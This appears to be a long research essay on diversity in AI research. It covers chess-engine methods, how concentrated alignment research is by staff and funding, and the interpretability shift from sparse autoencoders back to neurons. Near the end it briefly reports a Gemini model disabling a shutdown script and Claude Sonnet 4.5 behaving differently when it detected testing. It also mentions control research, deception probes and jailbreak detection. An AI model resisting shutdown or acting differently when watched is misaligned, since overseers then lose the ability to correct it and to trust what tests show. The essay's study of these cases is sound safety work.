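To make the players differ, Zahavy and colleagues recorded how often each player had each piece on each square, on average, along with its castling rights. Call this average ψ. During training, nine of the players earned a reward for winning and another for being different from the most similar player on the team. For player i, whose most similar teammate is j, the second reward in a position φ was

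(1 − (D/L)³) × φ · (ψ_i − ψ_j),

where D is the distance between the two players' averages and L is the distance the researchers wanted. The second part is large when the position is typical of player i and untypical of player j. The first part controls how much this matters. It is 0.875 when the players are half the desired distance apart, zero when they reach it, and negative beyond it, which draws them back together. Without this limit, such training tends to produce players that are either strong or different, but not both. The remaining player, player 0, earned rewards only for results.

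The players developed different habits. One often moved a bishop to the side of the board behind its pawns, and others castled earlier or later than their teammates. Zahavy and colleagues then tested the team on puzzles, including positions composed to fool computers. A smaller version of ordinary AlphaZero had solved only 12 percent of one such set and 4 percent of another. After training from the puzzle positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 76 and 96 percent. The puzzles were within its ability, but it had never seen positions like them in its own games.

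The team had no such practice. In the full-size experiment, player 0 alone matched or beat ordinary AlphaZero on most of the five puzzle sets. When all ten players searched and the team chose one answer based on how highly each player rated its best move, it solved about nine percentage points more than player 0 on a set of 200 hard puzzles. On the other four sets, the difference was less than two points either way. Ten searches take ten times as much computing as one, so Zahavy and colleagues checked whether the extra searching explained the gains by giving player 0 repeated attempts at one set of puzzles. A varied team still solved more with the same number of attempts.

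In fast games against ordinary AlphaZero, from 74 openings that gave one side a large advantage, the results were:

| Player used | Share of points | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 in every opening | 54.3% | 30 |
| Player chosen by past results in each opening | 57.2% | 50 |
| Best player in each opening, chosen with hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

Player 0 accounted for 30 points of the 50-point gain. It was stronger than ordinary AlphaZero even though it had no reward for being different, and Zahavy and colleagues suggest that it benefited from more varied training games and opponents. The other 20 points came from specialisation, since player 0 was the best overall but not the best in any single opening.

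Those 20 points depended on choosing the right player for each opening, which the researchers did by looking at each player's results in hundreds of other games from the same opening. Few research fields have such a record. On the puzzles, a player on the team often had the right answer, but the selection rule did not pick that player. Choosing a player before searching, or switching between players during a search, was no better than always using player 0.

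The experiment is good evidence that variety can help even when it leaves the strongest player with less practice. It doesn't show that a field should maintain rival methods, because all ten players used the same network design, search method and kind of training. A player with a different style also takes much less to support than a different method that needs its own experts and tools.

### When variety is worth its cost

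Keeping a minority approach alive makes the most sense when it could plausibly work where the dominant method fails, and when the dominant method already has so many people that one more would add little. The minority approach also needs enough people to get past its slow early stage, someone who can recognise success, and enough time for the field to use the results.

Learned evaluation in chess met most of these conditions by the 1990s. Its main weakness was speed, while hand-written evaluation was limited by what experts could put into rules, so the two were likely to fail for different reasons. Testing took few resources and ratings quickly showed how well a program played, so the field would have lost very little by having a few more people work on such programs. Botvinnik's Pioneer was a much worse candidate, because its developers had no reliable way to tell whether they were making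 progress.

Dropping an approach is also safer if somebody can easily resume it. Nasu and the KnightCap team published their methods in enough detail for others to reuse them, whereas Botvinnik's team left no working program that a later programmer could have run on a faster machine.

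## How concentrated is alignment research now?

The case for variety in alignment research depends partly on where its people and money go now. The best counts, from late 2025, are rough. They show dozens of active topics, but most of the work concerns large language models, and a few AI companies and one foundation support most of it.

### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online post from September of that year, counted 604 full-time staff at 67 organisations doing technical safety research. Its author had counted about 300 in 2022, and estimates that the number grows by 21 percent a year. Roughly 500 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The author found organisations with an AI search tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. Adding up the technical staff by category gives:

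| Main work of the organisation | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Language model safety | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Everything else | 60 | 10% |

These shares are approximate because the post puts each organisation in a single category. For example, it puts all of the 40 people it counts at the AI company Anthropic under interpretability, although Anthropic also has teams working on evaluations, oversight and other methods. The totals are also probably too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley replied that the center had about 18 technical staff, not ten, and that the list left out many Chinese groups and many academics who don't call their work AI safety.

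The largest gap in the September count is at the AI companies, where it includes only 90 people across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, which is mostly post-training. If none of them were already in the September count, the combined total would be about 1,100 people, and about 45 percent would work on iterative alignment. Without the company teams, no single kind of work has more than about a third of the people.

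It is hard to say which figure is fairer. Post-training is alignment research by any ordinary definition, but the same teams also improve the model as a product, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their time.

Arb Research, a consultancy, sorted the field's work in the year to 30 November 2025 into about 70 research agendas. It spent only about two hours on each, though it also asked 50 safety researchers to check the draft. One reader still found invented paper titles in an entry about his own company's work, and Arb Research corrected them. Its estimates of how many people work on each agenda are wide ranges, and they can't be added together because many people work on several.

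### The largest approaches

In the best-known form of post-training, people compare two of a model's answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers in place of chess players. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 percent of their comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In another version, an AI system compares the answers, guided by written principles that developers call a constitution or a model spec.

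Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 people are trying to work out which parts of a model carry out which computations. Another 50 to 100 work on sparse coding, mostly with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. A similar number look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept such as deception, so that a simple detector, called a probe, can flag them.

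Evaluation and monitoring involve at least as many people. Arb Research estimates that more than 100 people work on each of three areas: testing what models can do, attacking models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming), and building filters and monitors for models in use. Between 10 and 100 people work on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Another 5 to 50 work on *control*, the search for ways to get useful work out of a model without letting it do damage, even if the model is working against its developers.

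Arb Research lists 21 safety publications from Anthropic for the year, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI, six from Meta and none from xAI. Nearly all are about testing, monitoring, interpreting or retraining language models. Publication lists understate the companies' work, since much of OpenAI's public safety research appears in the reports it issues with new models.

### Minority approaches

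*Agent foundations* researchers want a mathematical account of what it means for a system to have goals. For example, they ask whether an AI that rewrites its own code would keep its original goals. The *learning-theoretic agenda* is a related attempt to build a theory of intelligent agents that covers both people and AIs, and to define what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with a person.

Researchers on *guaranteed-safe AI* want each output to come with a proof. People would write a formal safety specification and a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. An AI would then produce, say, the control software for a power grid, with a guarantee that it meets the specification in that model. A gatekeeper program would block any action without such a guarantee. How reliable the guarantee is in practice would depend on how accurate the model is. A smaller group tries to prove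 only that a training method would produce a safe system given enough data, time and network capacity.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. He started the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. People could use it for research or to check the actions that a less trustworthy AI proposes.

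Some researchers study how structure forms inside a network during training, an approach called *developmental interpretability*. They look for sudden changes in what the network has learned, hoping to catch a dangerous tendency as it appears. Others study the human brain. Steven Byrnes, for example, tries to work out how its circuits produce social and moral instincts, so that developers could build something similar into a future AI.

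Arb Research's estimates for these approaches are:

| Approach | Staff | Backers include |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | ARIA (a British government research agency), Coefficient Giving |
| Developmental interpretability | 10–50 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Manifund |
| Proofs about training methods | 5–10 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | ARIA, Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences |
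| Agents that modify themselves | 1–10 | None listed |
| Brain-like AI | 1–5 | Astera Institute |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA |

The September headcount gives a similar result. It lists eight people at agent foundations groups, four on other theory, one on provable safety and one on brain-like AI. Adding LawZero's ten and the eight at Timaeus, the main developmental interpretability group, makes 32, about 5 percent of the 604 people counted. Adding the 500 people in post-training to the 604 lowers the share to about 3 percent.

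Agent foundations has also shrunk while the rest of the field has grown. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had ten people working on it, but the count lists the institute's technical work as closed in 2024 and its remaining staff under advocacy. The three groups still working on agent foundations have fewer than ten people in total.

### Diverse by topic, narrow by assumption

A common way to measure concentration is to square each approach's share of the work and add up the squares. One divided by the result is the *effective number* of approaches:

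N = 1 / Σ s_i².

Four approaches with equal shares of the work give N = 4. If one has 97 percent of the work and the other three have 1 percent each, N is 1.06.

Arb Research lists 772 papers and posts, counting repeats, under 74 headings. The effective number of categories depends almost entirely on how finely the papers and posts are sorted.

| Way of dividing the 772 items | Largest share | Effective number |
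|---|---|---|
| 74 headings | 7% | 42 |
| 7 broad groups | 29% | 4.5 |
| Mainly about language models, or not | 82% | 1.4 |

The last row counts four of the broad groups as work on language models: training and monitoring them from outside, interpretability, evaluations, and using AI to supervise AI. The other three are theory, systems of several AIs, and safety by construction, which includes guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI. This division is crude, because some research in the first four groups deals with other kinds of learning system and some work on several AIs uses language models. A more careful sorting would change the 82 percent somewhat, but probably not the overall conclusion.

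The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort. Iterative alignment has 43 of the 772 items, or 6 percent, although it has the most people. Sparse coding has 44, with perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the staff. Company teams put much of their work into products, while interpretability researchers more often write papers.

A researcher can work on language models without being optimistic about them. According to Arb Research, the case for iterative alignment rests on the assumptions that these models "might scale to AGI" (AI that matches people in all areas), that progress will be fairly smooth, that models will not become good at deception without warning, and that training for the behaviour people want will prevent the behaviour they don't. Control researchers reject much of this, since they plan for a model that is already trying to deceive them. But both groups agree on what kind of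 system they need to make safe.

That shared view matters most if AI systems start to compute differently. A group of between one and ten people, working on what it calls high-actuation spaces, points out that probes and similar tools rely on the way today's networks compute. Those tools might not transfer to later systems that ran on something very different, such as brain-like hardware.

Other reviewers divide the field in ways that hide this. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's July 2026 report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorts research partly by stage, with separate parts on assessing risks and on specifying, building and verifying a system. Such a scheme can group very different methods together. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) puts training on human feedback in the same category as inferring people's goals from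 their behaviour. The companion website to Arb Research's review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), sorts agendas by problem. It lists 24 that could help with specifying human values, but only six that could help with keeping an AI willing to accept correction or shutdown.

The word "alignment" can cover more or less of the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from a language model, the researchers classed 1,178 of them, about 12 percent, as safety and reliability work and sorted these into eight categories. Their "AI alignment" category covers only post-training, so by that definition alignment research includes no other approaches.

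### Who decides the spending

Information about funding is fragmentary. Arb Research did not try to add up public funding, but its review lists backers for 61 of its 74 headings. AI companies appear under 41 of them. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and that paid for the review, appears under 26. Only nine of the 61 list neither. These counts don't show how much each backer gave, but they suggest that a change of mind at a handful of organisations would affect most of the field.

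The few available funding figures are hard to compare. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Google DeepMind reported spending £1.3 billion in 2024, but that figure leaves out most of its costs, such as the computing for its Gemini models. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up under 5 percent of staff at each of the five large AI companies it covers. If spending were proportional to staff, DeepMind's safety teams would have cost at most £65 million. By that rough estimate, DeepMind's safety budget could be about as large as Open Philanthropy's offer. Including computing time could make DeepMind's figure much larger.

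Companies have a similar weight in AI research generally. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google has spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to non-defence academic AI research. By 2024, companies were producing 90 percent of notable AI models. A university group that wants to test a safety method on the strongest models therefore usually must get a company's permission or use a weaker model.

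Employment is less concentrated than funding. The ten largest organisations in the September count have 47 percent of the 604 staff. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with 50 staff.

### Has AI research as a whole narrowed?

Alignment researchers take most of their tools from the rest of AI, so a narrowing of AI research would limit them too. Klinger and colleagues looked for such a narrowing in 1.84 million papers posted to a large online archive up to August 2020. They identified the AI papers by their vocabulary, used a program to sort the words into 750 topics, and dropped 193 topics as too general or too hard to interpret.

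They measured diversity in three ways. *Balance* depends on how evenly papers are spread over topics, and one version uses the same sum of squares as the effective number. The *Weitzman* measure adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each has. The *Rao–Stirling* measure combines the two:

diversity = Σ s_i s_j d_ij,

where s_i and s_j are the shares of two topics and d_ij is the distance between them, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a field divides its papers equally between two topics. If the distance is 1, its diversity is 0.5, counting each pair in both orders. If the distance is 0.2, its diversity is only 0.1. A measure like this would suit alignment research, where many topics have separate names but share a starting point.

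Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose sharply after 2012, as researchers applied deep learning to new problems, and levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure levelled off earlier. Some versions of the analysis showed a decline at the end of the period, but "stagnation" describes the results better than "narrowing".

The comparison between companies and other institutions looks clearer at first. In samples of 1,000 papers from each group, all published after 2015, the papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure. They focused more on language, computer vision and computing hardware, and less on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. They also averaged about twice as many citations, 26 against 14, so they probably had more influence than one would expect from their number alone.

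The difference is weaker when Klinger and colleagues compare individual organisations and adjust for how much each one publishes. Only five of their 18 estimates of the company effect are clearly different from zero, though all five indicate less diversity. Some leading universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, which may partly explain their narrowness, but the study cannot show whether the companies influence the universities or the reverse.

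Later researchers mostly agree that AI research is concentrating, but not on when this began. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) also found that academics covered a wider range of topics than companies, including the theoretical foundations of AI. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), Zhou, Pan and Ke sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences into 150 topics. The inequality between large and small topics fell until about 2012 and then rose. They think the rise may be due to deep learning.

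That puts the turning point about five years earlier than Klinger and colleagues did. The two studies used different measures and papers, and the choice of papers may explain much of the gap. Only 6 percent of the AI papers in the archive Klinger and colleagues used date from before 2013. Some of the increase in diversity they found after that may have come from more kinds of researchers starting to post there.

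Zhou and colleagues' data end in 2021, before the chatbot boom. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) covers later years and finds that computer science papers have been growing more alike in topic as researchers concentrate on deep learning and generative AI. In physics and mathematics, the variety of topics has hardly changed.

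## Has alignment research already dropped a method and gone back to it?

Interpretability researchers, about a fifth of the technical staff in the 2025 headcount, have already changed their main method once and partly changed back. They began by studying single neurons, the units that make up a network. Each neuron outputs one number, its activation, and the simplest way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, researchers found neurons that detected curves at particular angles. Other neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the most famous of these was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

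### Three colours in two neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) offered an explanation, suggesting that a network can store more concepts, or *features*, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of activations. The paper called this *superposition*. It works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input.

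Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with colours. Suppose a network has two neurons and must record the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each from 0 to 1. It can give each one a direction:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2).

These directions are 120 degrees apart. The network multiplies each direction by the amount of that colour and adds the results, so pure red becomes the point (1, 0) and pure green becomes roughly (−0.5, 0.87).

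A later layer measures how much red a point contains by multiplying the point by the red direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. It does the same for green and blue. For pure red the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can get the correct answer by setting negative readings to zero. If red and green are both at full strength, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identify the two colours but at half their true strength. With all three at full strength the point is (0, 0), the same as for black. Two neurons can therefore handle three features as long as no more than two are present at once.

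Somebody studying these neurons one at a time would be confused, because the first is positive for red and negative for green and blue, and the second is positive for green and negative for blue. Larger networks can store far more this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to do this by themselves. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This proved that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

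### How sparse autoencoders work, and why they spread

If a large model uses superposition, researchers have to find the feature directions before they can read anything. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for them. Its training data are recordings of the model's internal activity, each a list of numbers h. The first half of the autoencoder turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The second half multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get ĥ, its reconstruction of h. Training reduces

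‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of features in use),

where λ sets the penalty for using more features. Some versions penalise the sum of the strengths instead. In the colour example, the autoencoder could rebuild the point (1/3, 0) from a little red alone, or from full red with two thirds of green and two thirds of blue. The penalty makes it choose red alone. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. After training, a person or another language model looks at the text that activates each feature and writes a label for it.

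Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) made the method popular. The paper applied it to a small language model whose individual neurons were very hard to interpret, and concluded that the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science. The next year, Anthropic's researchers found millions of features in Claude Sonnet, a commercial model. Some of these features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images (*I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, 2024).

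Other researchers could follow the same recipe on any model whose internal activity they could record. They could measure progress by checking how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activity with a given number of features, and with more computing power they could train autoencoders with more features. They didn't have to train their own, because Google DeepMind released a large set called Gemma Scope and others followed. Full-width search had spread through chess for similar reasons. But chess programmers measured how often a program won, which was what everybody wanted to improve, whereas nobody wanted accurate reconstructions for their own sake.

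### Simple methods do better

In early 2025, two groups tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task. Both used probes, which they trained on labelled examples.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding autoencoder probes to five standard methods improved results on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline came from a front page. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on a validation set and then used it on new examples. Under ordinary conditions, they chose an autoencoder probe for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average score. Adding them also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or unbalanced, or when many labels were wrong. When the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in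 another language, a standard probe usually did better.

The same researchers report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that an autoencoder repeatedly seemed to help, but the advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a good simple alternative.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes meant to detect harmful requests in March 2025. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts used unfamiliar *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to trick a model into helping. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

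A linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder probes did worse partly because the autoencoders lost information. A linear probe scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts when it used the original autoencoder's reconstruction.

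The DeepMind team moved most of its effort elsewhere and suggested that the field had over-invested in the method. One task alone would have been weak evidence of over-investment, but other groups had found similar failures when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later showed how misleading the usual measure, reconstruction, could be. The paper tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Researchers who ranked autoencoders by reconstruction could therefore steadily improve their scores without finding many more of the features they wanted.

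In December 2025, the DeepMind team set out a new programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team admitted to "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it had tried to improve reconstruction scores instead of testing whether autoencoders were useful. It now starts from a task that matters for safety and tries the simplest methods first. When a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers needed no interpretability tools. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown did, and the model always complied.

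The same essay describes a case where such tools helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's tests, partly because it often detected it was being tested. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with this detection and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did not find a better direction than simpler methods did. Before the essay appeared, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field's goals was probably dead.

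### What sparse autoencoders are still good for

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that probing was the wrong test. A linear probe learns from examples that people have labelled, so it has a large advantage when somebody knows what to look for and has good data. Even a perfect autoencoder might not beat it. Marks thought the DeepMind result was weaker evidence about autoencoders than about the more general idea that detectors work better when they depend on a few concepts people understand.

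Marks was more interested in cases where no labels can separate the wanted behaviour from the unwanted. In one experiment, a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features to find and remove the part of the classifier that tracked gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it looked, but still thought harder versions would need interpretability.

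Nanda answered that the change of direction rested on many results. If autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, he argued, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they clearly outperform other methods. He agreed that they are useful for discovery, and his team's project included an example. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was detecting question marks, which worked because only the harmless training data contained questions. The researchers fixed the data, which also made the linear probe more trustworthy. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could catch this kind of error too, although someone has to think to look for it.

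Marks is probably right that sparse autoencoders deserve a place among interpretability tools. But many researchers had expected them to produce a complete and accurate list of the concepts inside a model, and a tool for finding things to investigate is much less than that.

### Back to neurons

Some researchers had never stopped studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with autoencoder features. This let them trace how a model reaches an answer, neuron by neuron, without training a second network.

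*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay by Nick Cammarata, brought the idea to a much larger audience in October 2026. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence for superposition and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that had built its earlier tools on sparse autoencoders. From a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

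Earlier estimates were far lower, but they measured different things.

| Year | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Neurons in ordinary models that a person could quickly explain | 35% |
| 2023 | Neurons that OpenAI's automated method could explain, by its most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2026 | Poles with one main job in Qwen3-32B | about 90% |

The two older figures differ by a factor of 20, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. Cammarata says the 90 percent depends on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored, and on what counts as a single job. Counting poles separately also raises the percentage. In the colour example, the first neuron's positive pole means red, and the second neuron's positive and negative poles mean green and blue. Three of the four poles therefore have one job, even though the network uses superposition. A high share of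 readable poles helps anyone who wants to read neurons, but it does not by itself rule out superposition.

Cammarata's evidence from image networks is more direct. He writes that the car feature that had seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that no later part of the network recovered the car from that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret before, and now 99 to 100 percent were. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* had explored a related idea in 2022 and reported that changing one part of a language model raised the share of readable neurons from 35 to 60 percent, though possibly by hiding other features.

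Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things began by detecting one thing and then expanded to others connected to it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, give a different reason why neurons looked confusing. Earlier researchers mostly studied what activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap also studied what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. Both times it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated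 concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, but most of these represent something related to the fact.

### How strong is the new case?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides Goodfire's most detailed measurements, from a newer Qwen model. For each piece of text, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in most of the model's neurons, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used them to judge whether a neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy test. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

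inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest version to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token, or word fragment, rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person cannot follow 286,000 neurons, however clear each one is. Researchers would have to rely on AI systems to do most of the reading, as Goodfire already does.

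Other critics have broader doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the findings apply to those labs' unpublished designs. Goodfire also has money at stake. OpenAI has held talks with it about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

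Some sparse autoencoders would still be needed even if neurons were readable. Each neuron adds its output to a running state that all the layers share, and both 2025 probing studies examined this state rather than neurons. The state has no natural units to read one by one, and superposition can occur there even if every neuron is readable. Ivanitskiy and colleagues still see ample evidence of superposition in real systems. They cite work on word representations in which "tie" is a blend of several meanings, including clothing and the results of competitions.

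In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap gave neurons the kind of test that sparse autoencoders had failed, using them to detect harmful text. Neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. None of this required extra training. Given the detection results, the best argument for neurons so far is that they take less compute and are more direct than sparse autoencoders.

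### Was this faster than in chess?

*Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023, and the two critical probing studies followed 16 and 17 months later. Arora and colleagues published their case for neurons in January 2026, a little over two years after the method became popular. In chess, Stockfish adopted a neural network 25 years after NeuroChess's defeats.

Interpretability researchers could change methods more easily than chess programmers could. They could test a sparse autoencoder against a linear probe on an open model with modest computing power. Returning to neurons was also simple because every model already has them, whereas chess programmers had to wait for someone to design a network that was fast enough. Above all, sparse autoencoders were performing worse than simpler methods. Chess programmers had much less reason to look for a replacement because hand-written evaluation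 kept winning games.

The years spent on autoencoders still produced open tools, a way to explore a model without knowing what to look for, and several discoveries about what models represent, including whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. Researchers also became stricter about comparing new methods with simple ones.

Researchers had good reason in 2023 to doubt that individual neurons could be interpreted. In the model that Anthropic studied for *Towards Monosemanticity*, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the AI agents that now describe neurons by the thousand did not exist. But researchers accepted superposition as the explanation on little direct evidence from large networks, and then seldom checked whether autoencoder features were better than plain neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of one such comparison, a 2024 study on geographical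 facts in which neurons did better. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features, and they describe this finding as the first of its kind. Other groups could have run a similar comparison much earlier with little effort, which is the best reason to call the move to autoencoders premature.

It is too early to say whether the field has chosen correctly, because the strongest evidence for using neurons is only weeks old and much of it comes from one company. The change was also small, because researchers switched between two ways of interpreting the same networks, using much the same skills and equipment. Switching within two years would be much harder if the field had committed to the wrong kind of AI system.

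## Is alignment research settling too early?

Alignment research as a whole has made two bets that are bigger than the one on sparse autoencoders and would take longer to undo. The first is that the most powerful future AI systems will resemble today's language models. The second is that developers can make such systems safe mostly by post-training them, then testing and monitoring the result. The evidence for the first bet is much better, and a good argument for one may not support the other.

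### The pull of a good benchmark

Post-training gives quick, measurable results and benefits from more computing power, two advantages that also helped full-width search spread. A researcher can retrain a small model in under an hour and use a public benchmark to check whether it flatters users less. Training on AI feedback also lets a developer replace slow human raters with computing power.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) claims that "homogeneity kills research" because shared tools and benchmarks keep AI researchers working on language models and narrow the range of ideas they explore. Its argument against the models themselves is weaker. It says their errors compound as they write, which makes long tasks unreliable, but by 2026 agents built on language models could run research projects for up to two days.

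Those agents came from an experiment at Anthropic that is also a good test of how benchmarks affect a field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents one alignment failure at a time, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) or power seeking. Each team tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared their results. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

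The agents' methods converged strongly. On sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which the agents read before they started. Human newcomers also start by reading the dominant literature, so a field could narrow in the same way without anyone intending it.

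It is much less clear that the narrowing did any harm. Teams that explored more widely did not get better scores. On two of the ten failures, the agents changed their main training method once another performed better. Chen and colleagues also tried to force originality by having an AI judge reject overly familiar proposals. The resulting methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new methods did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. These are only two trials, and their mixed results give no general reason to prefer unusual methods.

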